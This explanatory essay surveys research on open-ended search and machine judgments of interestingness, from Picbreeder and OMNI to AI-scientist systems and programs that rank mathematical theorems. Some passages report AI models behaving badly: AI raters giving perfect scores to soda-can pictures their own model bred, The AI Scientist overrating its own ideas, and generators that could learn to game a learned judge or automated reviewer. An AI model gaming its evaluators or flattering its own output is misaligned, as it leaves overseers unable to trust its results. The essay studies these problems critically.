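Every picture on Picbreeder came from a small neural network. The network takes a point's position, including its distance from the centre, and returns a colour for that point. Running it on every point draws the whole picture. The network combines simple mathematical functions, some of which produce familiar patterns. For example, a sine wave makes stripes, and a bell curve makes a symmetrical shape because it falls away equally on both sides of its peak. Even so, almost all random networks of this kind draw nothing recognisable.

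A visitor saw 15 pictures, selected one or more as parents, and pressed a button to get 15 new ones. The program made these by randomly changing the parents' networks using NEAT, the method from the maze experiments. Visitors could publish a picture they were happy with. Anyone could then branch from it, which meant breeding from a copy while the original stayed on the site.

Picbreeder dealt with user fatigue by letting people branch, which meant starting from a picture that had already been published. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) note that a person breeding pictures alone usually lasts 10 to 20 generations. The average published picture took about 20 generations in its own session, but about 151 counting the earlier sessions it built on. By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 pictures, and 88% of them had branched from another. Of the 763 that visitors rated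 highly, only about 2% had taken 20 generations or fewer in total.

Visitors' ratings partly predicted which pictures would lead to other good ones. Highly rated pictures had about four times as many highly rated children as the average picture. But most highly rated pictures had parents that were not highly rated, so a site that only allowed branching from favourites would have missed most of its best pictures.

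Picbreeder had about 500 registered users in 2010. One of them had published over 2,500 pictures, and the ten most productive had published more than half of the site's highly rated pictures. Picbreeder is therefore better evidence of what a few enthusiasts can find than of what people in general would choose.

### How a face became a car

Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, bred a picture of a car by accident. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, he describes branching from an alien face that another visitor had bred, hoping to get more alien faces. As he kept breeding, the eyes moved down the picture and turned into wheels. Stanley concludes that only someone who wasn't looking for the car could have found it, because someone who wanted a car would never have picked a face.

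Stanley had a goal at first, but dropped it when something better turned up. Other visitors also arrived with pictures in mind, but the site as a whole had no goal, and visitors were free to drop theirs. Stanley also had to recognise the car when it appeared. Someone who had never seen a car would have seen the wheels as two dark discs under a blob, and might well have chosen a different picture next.

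### Turning the pictures into targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six Picbreeder pictures again by setting each one as a target. They used the same NEAT software and the same kind of network, but replaced the visitor's choices with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target. The score compared the brightness of each point and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. Each generation had 150 candidates instead of 15, and each of the 20 runs per target could last for 30,000 generations.

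| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that succeeded | Average generations when successful | Connections in the original network | Average connections when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 75 | – |
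| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 57 | – |

The program could draw a skull, since it had already done so in 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley blame deception. The ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so a search with a more accurate measure of resemblance would only have discarded them more reliably. The one run that reached the eye did so by correcting the picture piece by piece. The researchers think the successful networks were larger than the originals for the same reason, because each correction added some structure. The simple pattern is weaker evidence for this explanation, because its original network came from one of Picbreeder's random starting networks and could hardly have been smaller.

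However, the comparison puts searches with an objective at a disadvantage, because Picbreeder's visitors didn't need that particular skull and would have been happy with thousands of other pictures. Similarly, someone wins the lottery most weeks, but last week's winner is very unlikely to win again. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They argue that researchers should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can repeat one of them.

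The experiment therefore shows that resemblance to a distant target is a poor guide to stepping stones. It doesn't show that a broader aim, such as breeding something recognisable, would fail too. Earle and colleagues note that later searches for these targets, which also rewarded diversity, did better.

### Inside the networks

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can copy the pictures almost perfectly. It repeatedly adjusts all of a network's connections to reduce its error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues rearranged the Picbreeder networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple into regular layers without changing what each network computed. For each picture, they then gave a new network the same layout with random connection strengths and trained it by gradient descent to return the right colour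 at every point.

The two skulls look identical, but the networks that draw them work differently. Each unit has an output at every point of the image, so researchers can draw that output as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The units of the trained network produce a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer.

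Kumar and colleagues then varied one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder skull, varying one connection opened and closed the mouth, and varying another made an eye wink. In the apple, a single connection swung the stem from side to side. The same kind of change to a trained network distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. They call the trained networks "fractured" because they handle the same feature in separate places, and "entangled" because changing one feature disturbs others. The difference remained when they trained networks with more conventional units, and when they changed a random combination of connections instead of one.

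Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, so everything that came later built on it. The network trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull learned its two sides separately. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models have the same weakness, and that it limits them most on new problems, where they have little data. Three small pictures can't establish this hypothesis. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that networks organised like Picbreeder's are less likely to lose what they have learned when they learn something new.

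The absence of a goal may not be the only cause. Picbreeder's visitors saw the effects of random changes to a network in every generation. A network whose offspring were mostly garbled would have given them little to choose from, so it would probably have left fewer descendants. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) found a case on the site where a well-organised network structure made pictures more successful at reproducing. Picbreeder was therefore selecting for much the same property that Kumar and colleagues tested. Nothing in gradient descent favoured this property, because the network only had to match one fixed picture.

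NEAT starts with small networks, which may also have helped. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, because Woolley and Stanley also used NEAT and still got oversized networks when they set a target.

### AI models in the visitors' place

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and had vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, choose the pictures. At the start of each session, the model saw 100 pictures from a shared archive, including the highest rated, the most branched, the newest and some at random. It branched from one of these or started from scratch, chose parents for 20 generations, and then published one picture with a title. Separate copies of the model rated the archive's pictures from 1 to 5.

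Each version of the experiment had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it with six random seeds, which set the program's chance events. They compared the results with 9,758 pictures that people had published on the original site. The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Sakana AI, which employs several of the researchers, says in its summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), that the models had no target picture and no explicit definition of progress. But they did have a general goal, because their instructions were to breed pictures that resemble "familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder's visitors could ignore objects altogether, and one prolific visitor kept to plain shapes and straight lines.

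The researchers measured each archive with three main scores. *Semantic recall* uses a list of 1,824 nouns. For each noun, an AI model that can compare words with pictures finds the best match in the archive, and the score is the average strength of these matches. *Visual coverage* measures how widely the pictures are spread. A program picks 100 pictures that are as different from each other as possible, then calculates

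coverage = the largest distance from any picture in the archive to the nearest of those 100

*Semantic coverage* does the same with one-sentence captions, which Gemini writes for the pictures. Higher is better on all three.

| Who or what chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini, remembering one earlier step | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
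| The same, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Gemini, remembering ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Gemini, remembering the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
| Gemini with 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

In the standard version, Gemini filled its archives with dozens of slight variations on the same few pictures, such as foxes and fishbones. Making some selections at random helped it move beyond these, but too much randomness made the results harder to recognise. A few recognisable pictures appeared even when every selection during breeding was random and Gemini only decided where to branch and what to rate highly.

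Memory had a more erratic effect. With no memory, Gemini often published duplicates, and remembering a single step helped a lot. Remembering ten steps was worse than remembering one, and several archives filled up with soda cans seen from above. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), shows one run in which every picture on the top-rated list is a soda-can lid with a perfect score. The raters were copies of the model that had bred the lids, so they were likely to rate them highly. Variety recovered when Gemini could remember the whole session, but the researchers had also told it not to publish anything redundant or boring, which may explain the improvement.

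Personas increased variety the most. A language model wrote 1,000 one-line personas, such as "You act like a plumber searching for leaks in the visual pipes", and the researchers assigned one at random to each session. With only ten personas, each tended to return to its own part of the archive. One looking for the colour of terracotta published a long series of nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personas, a session rarely found its own persona's earlier work among the 100 pictures on offer, so it had to start from something less familiar.

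### Why similar scores hide a clear difference

With 1,000 personas, the models came close to people on semantic recall and visual coverage. They scored slightly higher than people on semantic coverage, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the models' average. Earle and colleagues still found the human pictures sharper, more varied and more evocative.

The scores miss much of this because semantic recall counts only the best picture for each noun, and coverage depends on whichever picture is furthest from the chosen 100. Adding a thousand copies of the same fox picture to an archive could leave all three scores almost unchanged, but a person browsing it would see little except foxes.

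Meaningless pictures don't lower the scores either. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the archives with 1,000 personas were busy, mostly grey patterns that a person can't interpret. These patterns may even have raised semantic coverage, because a model can describe each one differently. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which a model identifies as something definite where people see only noise. A few personas had tastes that favored such patterns, including one with a taste for bad television reception.

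A fourth measure, tree balance, shows that the models favoured certain pictures. It is high when the branches of the archive's family tree are similar in size, and low when most pictures descend from a few. People scored 0.363 and the standard version of Gemini 0.235. Making a quarter of the selections random raised Gemini's score only to 0.249, because Gemini still chose where to branch and kept returning to the same pictures. The 1,000 personas scored 0.476, but pure chance scored 0.540, so a balanced tree is not evidence of good choices.

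The lineages of two car images illustrate the difference. In one, people went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. In the other, Gemini went from "Chrome Bird" to "Driver's Seat" and "Dashboard View", then through several more chrome images to "Chrome Roadster" and finally "Chrome Streamliner". Turning a bird into a car seat was a lucky accident much like Stanley's, but Gemini then stayed with cars, much as language models asked for research ideas tend to repeat themselves. The researchers chose these two lineages as examples, so we can't tell from them how large a typical leap is.

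Earle and colleagues also varied the connections of a skull that a smaller Gemini model had bred. Unlike the skull from gradient descent, it changed smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no single connection opened its mouth or made it wink. Perhaps NEAT is enough to produce the smoothness, and the finer control depends on who chooses the images. This is only a guess from one skull, which was cruder than the one people had bred.

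No panel of people has compared the archives without knowing who made them. The researchers, who did know, judged the human pictures to be better, and the scores come from AI models. For semantic coverage, Gemini wrote the captions for pictures that Gemini had chosen. A blind comparison might confirm the gap, or show that the best archives are nearly as good as the human one without their grey patterns. Earle and colleagues propose studies with human judges as a next step.

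The conditions also differed in that people could stop after one generation or continue for hundreds, while the models had to breed for exactly 20. The researchers had first let the models decide when to publish, but the models tended to publish almost immediately and to treat every small variation as worth sharing. This suggests the fixed length helped the models more than it held them back.

Newer models don't necessarily choose better. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and a current model might improve on it, but in a shorter test Gemini 3 Pro did worse and kept returning to mushrooms. Earle and colleagues suggest that training models on problems with checkable answers may make them less inclined to choose on a whim. If so, more training of that kind could make a model better at mathematics without making it more likely to stop developing a face when it sees a possible car.

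## OMNI, which asks a language model what people would find interesting

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to choose what a learning agent should practise next, three years before Earle and colleagues used AI models to choose pictures. They called the method OMNI, for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness. Two of the four researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had earlier introduced novelty search.

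The paper argues that hand-made formulas for interest keep failing because a program that maximises a formula will find whatever scores well, such as a screen of static or a robot that stops in a slightly different place. People can recognise an interesting task without a formula. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the American judge Potter Stewart, who couldn't define obscenity but said he knew it when he saw it. They expect a language model to have learned this ability from human writing, and they call a foundation model used to judge interest a model of interestingness.

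### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI combines the language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting with learning progress, so a task must rate highly on both to get much practice. It repeats the following steps throughout training.

1. It tests the agent on every task and corrects each success rate for luck, using the rate that an agent acting at random achieves:

 corrected rate = (agent's rate − random rate) / (1 − random rate)

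2. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the corrected rate. Learning progress is the gap between them, whether the agent is improving or getting worse, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. A further formula magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 80% to 90%.
3. It takes the task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting. It then tells the language model that the agent can do this task well, and asks which of the other tasks are boring. It repeats this with the best remaining task, adding to the list of things the agent can do, until every task has a label.
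4. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
5. It divides every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1, and uses them as the probabilities of practising each task.

Suppose an agent can collect one log and is improving faster at collecting seven logs than at making a pickaxe. The language model labels collecting seven logs as boring and making a pickaxe as interesting.

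| Task | Learning progress | Share of practice from progress alone | Weight after the filter | Share of practice with OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect seven logs | 0.30 | 75% | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| Make a pickaxe | 0.10 | 25% | 0.10 | 99.7% |

The real program also rescales the progress figures before applying the filter, which would change the 75% and 25% to about 73% and 27%.

Multiplying the weights makes wrongly labelling a task boring more harmful than wrongly labelling it interesting. The agent will hardly ever practise a task that the language model wrongly labels boring, however much it could learn. It will still spend little time on a task wrongly labelled interesting unless it is making progress on it.

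### Tests in three simulated worlds

The first test used Crafter, the game in which Lidayan and colleagues compared children and adults with curious agents. Zhang and colleagues removed the need to survive and kept 15 tasks, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which were versions of the same 15 with larger numbers, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks, which the program always counted as failures. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, and the researchers ran each method ten times. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time.

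The second test used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Its 1,364 tasks were sequences of up to five instructions, such as going to a ball and then opening a door.

The third used AI2-THOR, a realistic three-dimensional kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. Given what the agent could and couldn't do, GPT-4 suggested three new tasks at a time and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. Here a task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 60%.

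| Tasks learned (median) | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely practised them. This is probably because the harder tasks require the agent to gather the same materials many times. In BabyAI, every method failed most tasks, and even OMNI's average success rate was below 1%.

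These results show that a good filter makes learning progress much more useful. They are weaker evidence that the language model had learned what people find interesting, because the designers had decided which Crafter tasks were interesting. They also put three examples in the prompt GPT-3 used to judge those tasks. In one of them, the agent can already collect wood, and the correct answers label collecting two or three wood as boring. GPT-3 therefore didn't need to have learned from human writing that repetition is dull. The BabyAI prompt also contained worked examples, which explained that recombinations of familiar instructions are not interesting.

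Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with an "oracle", a filter they had programmed with their own labels. The two performed almost equally well in the main tests. This confirms that the language model could apply the designers' standard, but it doesn't show that other people would have chosen the same tasks.

In the kitchen, GPT-4 had no examples to copy, but the comparison was less fair. The other two methods practised randomly generated tasks of up to ten stages, such as picking up and breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. GPT-4 suggested tasks like picking up a knife. Each method's total also included only tasks it had tried itself. OMNI may therefore have led as much because GPT-4 suggested easier tasks as because it suggested more interesting ones.

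### What bores a person may still teach an agent

Two further tests in Crafter used different kinds of boring task. In one, the researchers joined pairs of tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle.

The other test added synonyms, so the agent might have to "gather wood" as well as "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, as most people would. But the agent didn't know any English, so it had to learn the two instructions separately, just as it did "collect wood" and "place table". With OMNI, the agent learned 307 tasks in this test, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone, while with the oracle it learned 389. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent had no knowledge of language, the total with OMNI rose to 393.

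This supports an objection that Herrmann and Schmidhuber make to OMNI. They argue that OMNI in effect selects for what a human would want to learn next, but humans and machines know different things and learn differently, so what helps one may not help the other. They add that a language model can't inspect itself to see what it is about to understand, and has to judge material from the outside. The synonym test shows that a model can adjust for a different learner if given an accurate description of that learner. But the researchers noticed the problem because they had an oracle to compare with, and a system exploring unfamiliar territory wouldn't have one.

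### OMNI-EPIC, which writes its own worlds

In Crafter and the kitchen, the agent could only do what those worlds allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this limit by having language models write new environments as code. Like POET, the system invents challenges and trains agents on them, but it isn't confined to obstacle courses. It can also create tasks such as a football match or a search for a person in a two-storey building.

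The system keeps an archive of tasks, including those that its agents failed to learn, and starts it with three descriptions written by the researchers. It then repeats this loop:

1. It picks a task from the archive at random and finds the most similar ones, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
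2. A language model turns the description into code for a physics simulator. The code sets up the world, the rewards, the conditions for ending an attempt and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
3. Another language model compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. If it judges the task uninteresting, the system discards it.
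4. An agent trains on the task for two million steps. It starts from a copy of the agent that learned the most similar earlier task.
5. If the agent succeeds, the task enters the archive. If it fails, a language model revises the task, perhaps by changing the reward or removing obstacles. A task that remains too hard enters the archive as a failure.

Judging interestingness a second time, in step 3, is useful because the model that proposes tasks sees only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a scientist getting an idea after reading a few papers and then searching the literature to check whether it is new.

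In one run, agents controlling a small wheeled robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected only one task as uninteresting. One starting task was to cross a bridge with gaps, and early in the run the system invented a bridge with moving segments. It later combined the two, and an agent that had learned to cross the moving segments also learned to cross the combined bridge. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks did not include a box.

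Faldor and colleagues also ran the loop for 200 rounds without training any agents, assuming instead that every task could be learned. This produced a much wider range of tasks, but didn't test whether an agent could learn them. The robot in the experiment can push things but can't pick them up, so it couldn't do one task that involves picking up bricks, scrap metal and planks on a building site while avoiding a bulldozer.

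### Which parts of OMNI-EPIC matter

The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Agents that started from an earlier agent learned a median of 63% of tasks, compared with 37% for agents that started from scratch. The other changes affected which tasks the system proposed:

| Change | Tasks learned in the run shown |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Random examples from the archive instead of similar ones | 5 |
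| No examples of failed tasks | 7 |
| No mention of learnability in the request for a new task | 0 |

The last result suggests that a language model asked only for interesting tasks will propose ones that are far too hard. But the researchers also changed the request to ask for rich environments with many different objects, which may have made the tasks harder still.

Faldor and colleagues also tried removing either the archive or every request for interesting tasks. Each change made the tasks less varied, according to a program that compared their descriptions and code. The full system did better on the measure from Enhanced POET, which counts tasks of suitable difficulty that agents eventually solve. These results are useful evidence for the method because neither measure relies on a language model's judgment of what is interesting.

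The researchers preferred a stricter count, which includes a task only if a language model rates it as interesting. This gave the full system an obvious advantage, since a language model had already filtered its tasks in the same way. Both counts were identical for the full system because the model rated every learned task as interesting. Either the system was very good at proposing interesting tasks, or the model's standard for interestingness was very low.

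People could have settled this by judging whether the tasks were interesting, but in the paper's human study they judged only whether the robot had completed them. Fifty participants watched videos of the robot, and their judgments agreed with the automatic test of success 72.7% of the time.

### The AI Scientist, which scores its own ideas

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, applied a similar method to research. Their system proposes machine learning experiments, runs them, writes a paper and reviews it. People provide a small working program as a starting point, and a language model suggests changes that might be worth studying. The model scores each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and stores it in an archive that it consults before proposing another. It also searches the literature and discards ideas that it finds too similar to published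 work.

One idea concerned a small network that generates points forming simple flat shapes, such as the outline of a dinosaur. The system proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail, and rated the idea 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty. After the system ran the experiments and wrote the paper, its own automated reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it.

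The 9 may still have been right, because a good idea can lead to a poor paper, and Lu and colleagues also thought the direction was interesting. But they acknowledge that the system tends to overrate its ideas. In the runs that produced this paper, the best model proposed or started with 51 ideas, and 49 passed its own novelty check, so the check gave it little help in deciding which to pursue. The 38 papers it completed averaged 3.8 from the automated reviewer, while papers accepted at a leading conference average about 6. Different runs, and even different models, often came up with very similar ideas.

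A later version, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), makes more of its choices during the experiments. It keeps the self-assigned scores in the mode that starts from a human-written program. In the other mode, the system writes its own program and tries many variations of an experiment, which form a branching tree. A language model chooses which variations to develop based on their results, how training went and the quality of their graphs. At the end of each stage, it picks the most promising one to continue from. These choices depend much more on evidence than a score given before any work begins, but they help only after the system has settled on an idea.

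The researchers sent three of this version's papers to a workshop at a major conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance at the workshop, which accepts 70% of submissions. No one edited the papers, but people had picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this help, along with others and at greater cost. That is a fair defence of its ability to write a paper, but it doesn't show that the system could have picked out the same three by itself. The researchers also list naive and underdeveloped ideas among its common failures.

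### What newer systems select for

Some newer systems leave out the judgement of interest and rely on learnability. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, use a language model to write practice levels for Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter. Their program scores a level by

learnability = p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one that it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09. The program picks a high-scoring level from among those the agent solves at least half the time, and the language model writes a new level based on it. This improved the average score in the full game by 17% over the best earlier method, and agents won some late battles that no earlier method had won.

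The program doesn't need a model of interestingness because it has the fixed goal of playing Craftax well. The language model receives information about the agent's performance in the full game and designs levels to improve it. This makes sense when someone already knows what the agent should learn, but it leaves open what a system without such a goal should do. Similarly, *DéjàQ* (2026) evolves problems to be diverse, learnable and verifiable, and its title doesn't list interestingness as a criterion.

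Researchers also use language models to compare finished ideas. In *EvoScientist* (2026), a model judged pairs of research ideas for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. Human experts also compared ideas, and across four rival systems they preferred EvoScientist's for novelty in 82.5% of comparisons and for feasibility in about 64%. These comparisons evaluate the system's output and don't decide what it works on. They are still better evidence than a system's scores for its own ideas, because being generous to both ideas doesn't help a judge choose the better one.

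### Can a system learn to please the judge?

A learned judge avoids the crude errors of a formula, but a program can still exploit it. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one in a hundred dull tasks. Few dull tasks will get through if the generator isn't trained on the judge's verdicts. But a generator trained to win approval may learn what those few tasks have in common and produce almost nothing else, even though the judge has not changed.

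Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and warn that training a task generator to satisfy a model of interestingness may eventually make the model's judgments useless. OMNI runs little risk of this in Crafter, where the list of tasks is fixed and the agent gets no reward for a favorable judgment. OMNI-EPIC is at more risk because it keeps proposing tasks until one passes, but it doesn't train the generator on the judgments. Even without such training, shared preferences between the generator and the evaluator can cause problems, as when copies of Gemini gave perfect ratings to the soda-can lids that Gemini had bred.

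An automated reviewer would be particularly easy to game. Yamada and colleagues' reviewer agreed with conference decisions about as often as two groups of human reviewers agree with each other. But it accepted about half of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. A system trained to satisfy it could succeed with many weak papers.

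Zhang and colleagues propose, but don't test, a way to keep correcting the judge with human feedback. People would regularly rate the tasks the judge had approved, and the researchers would retrain it on those ratings. A similar method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise.

The most important part of the proposal is that people keep giving feedback. A judge that does well on human-made examples may do badly on what a machine invents. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that the models whose judgments best matched people's on human-written maths problems did not reliably match them best on machine-written ones. People would therefore have to rate the system's latest output, not just old examples. A small sample of that output would be enough to reveal an archive full of soda cans.

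Human feedback would work less well where raters can't tell what is good. A person can quickly see that a robot is repeating itself, but may need days to decide whether a new theorem will lead to further results, and by then the system may have produced thousands more. Human feedback also wouldn't correct a mistake that people and the language model both make. Like GPT-3, most raters would probably have labeled "gather wood" a boring task for an agent that could already collect wood, unless someone had told them that the agent didn't understand English.

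## What mathematicians find interesting, and whether programs can predict it

It may take days to decide whether a new theorem will lead anywhere, but mathematicians have made such decisions for centuries and left records of them. Authors state a few results in the introduction of a paper and leave the rest for later sections. Contributors to libraries of computer-checked proofs mark some theorems as main results. Researchers can therefore compare a program's ranking of theorems with those mathematicians picked out.

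Mathematics also makes it easy to separate interest from truth, because a computer can check a proof but can't determine from the proof alone whether the result is interesting. A program could start from the axioms, apply the rules of logic in every possible way, and print true statements forever. Early AI researchers called this the British Museum algorithm, and *What makes a theorem interesting?* notes that it yields almost nothing people would call mathematics. After printing "1 + 1 = 2", it would eventually print "1 + 1 + 0 = 2" and "1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2". Even the AI proofs of 2026 mostly settled questions that people had chosen.

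### Criteria written by hand

*AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes one of the first programs to choose what to study in mathematics. AM began with 115 basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb, called heuristics. It defined new concepts, looked for examples of them and proposed conjectures, but it couldn't prove anything. The heuristics suggested tasks, each with reasons attached. AM used the reasons to rate each task and always worked on the one rated highest.

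One heuristic was to generalise any concept that had very few examples. AM found few pairs of equal sets, so it loosened the definition of equality. This produced the relation "has the same length as", from which AM developed the natural numbers. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to the number of divisors and arrived at the numbers with exactly two, which are the primes. It then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. In a couple of hours it defined about 300 concepts, and mathematicians already knew about half of them.

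AM stalled because its heuristics never changed. They worked well near set theory, but became less useful as new concepts moved further from it. Lenat therefore designed his next program, EURISKO, to modify its own heuristics. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the program considered about a thousand new mathematical concepts in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting, and that a person later confirmed this judgment. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was powerful for set theory or number theory. EURISKO did better at a war game, where its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Lenat had removed bad heuristics by hand about every 12 hours of running time, and claimed 60% of the credit for the first win.

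Lenat's explanation is that AM made new concepts by altering short LISP programs. LISP is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often gave another useful concept, whereas the same kind of change to a heuristic nearly always gave a useless one. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, therefore stress how much a discovery program's success depends on how it represents ideas. Lenat also considered whether AM's heuristics seemed sensible only because they encoded mathematics people already knew, but strongly believed that this was not so.

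Later programs used fewer, more explicit criteria. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from 1988, proposed conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines, and kept those that its earlier conjectures didn't already imply. Simon Colton's HR, from around 2000, scored concepts for properties such as novelty, applicability and comprehensibility. Two of its measures are simple enough to write out:

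applicability = examples / (examples + non-examples)

comprehensibility = 1 / number of steps needed to construct the concept

Eight of the numbers from 1 to 20 are prime, so primality has an applicability of 0.4 on those numbers. The property "is equal to itself" has an applicability of 1 and takes very few steps to construct, so a program that ranked concepts by either measure alone would put it above primality.

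### A program that learns its own measure

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, a system that builds concepts the way HR did but uses a program to search for the measure of interestingness.

1. It starts with a few definitions, such as zero, equality and a function that adds one.
2. It applies one of nine rules to create a new definition, or one of four to create a conjecture. For example, one rule turns "x × z = y" into "there is some z for which x × z = y", which means that x divides y.
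3. An automatic prover tries to prove or refute the conjectures.
4. A short program, the interest measure, scores the new definitions and statements, and FERMAT uses the scores to choose what to build on.
5. After 60 seconds, the researchers count how many items FERMAT has found from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems in an introductory number theory textbook.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rewrites the interest measures that led to the most items, and the cycle repeats 64 times. In a version called EvoAbstract, the model also extracts useful pieces of the best programs for later programs to reuse. The researchers ran the same tests on a number system with 27 elements, using a list of 67 items.

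| How FERMAT chose what to build on | Items found, starting from zero and adding one | Starting from basic arithmetic | Starting from the 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Five of HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Measures GPT-4o wrote in one attempt (average) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved measures | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
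| Evolved measures with reusable pieces | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The evolved measures clearly beat the hand-written ones, especially when FERMAT started from arithmetic. Reusable pieces made no reliable difference, since the figure of 24.0 varied widely between runs. GPT-4o's attempts were often little better than random choice, so a language model that has read a lot of mathematics can't necessarily write a formula for what makes a concept interesting.

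Even with the best measures, FERMAT found only about an eighth of the textbook list in a run. These measures scored equality too highly, which filled the system with redundant statements. When FERMAT did discover primes, it had usually accumulated so many other concepts that it couldn't do much with the primes.

FERMAT earned a reward only for items that people had put in a textbook, so its measure of interestingness depended on what people had selected. In its review of earlier work, Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* instead describes the measure as learned from the system's own exploration, independently of what people select. An excellent concept that nobody had thought of would have earned no reward. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn which steps lead towards known mathematics, but not that the same measure would work for identifying good new mathematics.

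### Which theorems people single out

In that study, published in November 2026, Silvère Gangloff learned a measure directly from mathematicians' choices. These choices come mainly from Mathlib, the largest library of proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Contributors have marked 3,205 of Mathlib's 237,115 hand-written theorems as main results. Others appear on curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum. A third group, which barely overlaps with the first two or they with each other, consists of theorems with names, such as Fermat's little theorem.

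Gangloff describes each theorem by 15 features that a computer can calculate as soon as someone has proved it:

- Six describe the size and content of the statement: its length, the number of arguments of each of four kinds, and how much it differs from earlier results.
- Four measure how hard the statement is for a language model to predict, using two models, each with and without the preceding text.
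- Five describe the proof: its length relative to the statement, its size with every earlier result written out in full, the longest chain of results beneath it, the mix of subfields it draws on, and how much the theorem differs from the results it uses.

The program converts each feature into a percentile within the theorem's subfield, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₅f₁₅

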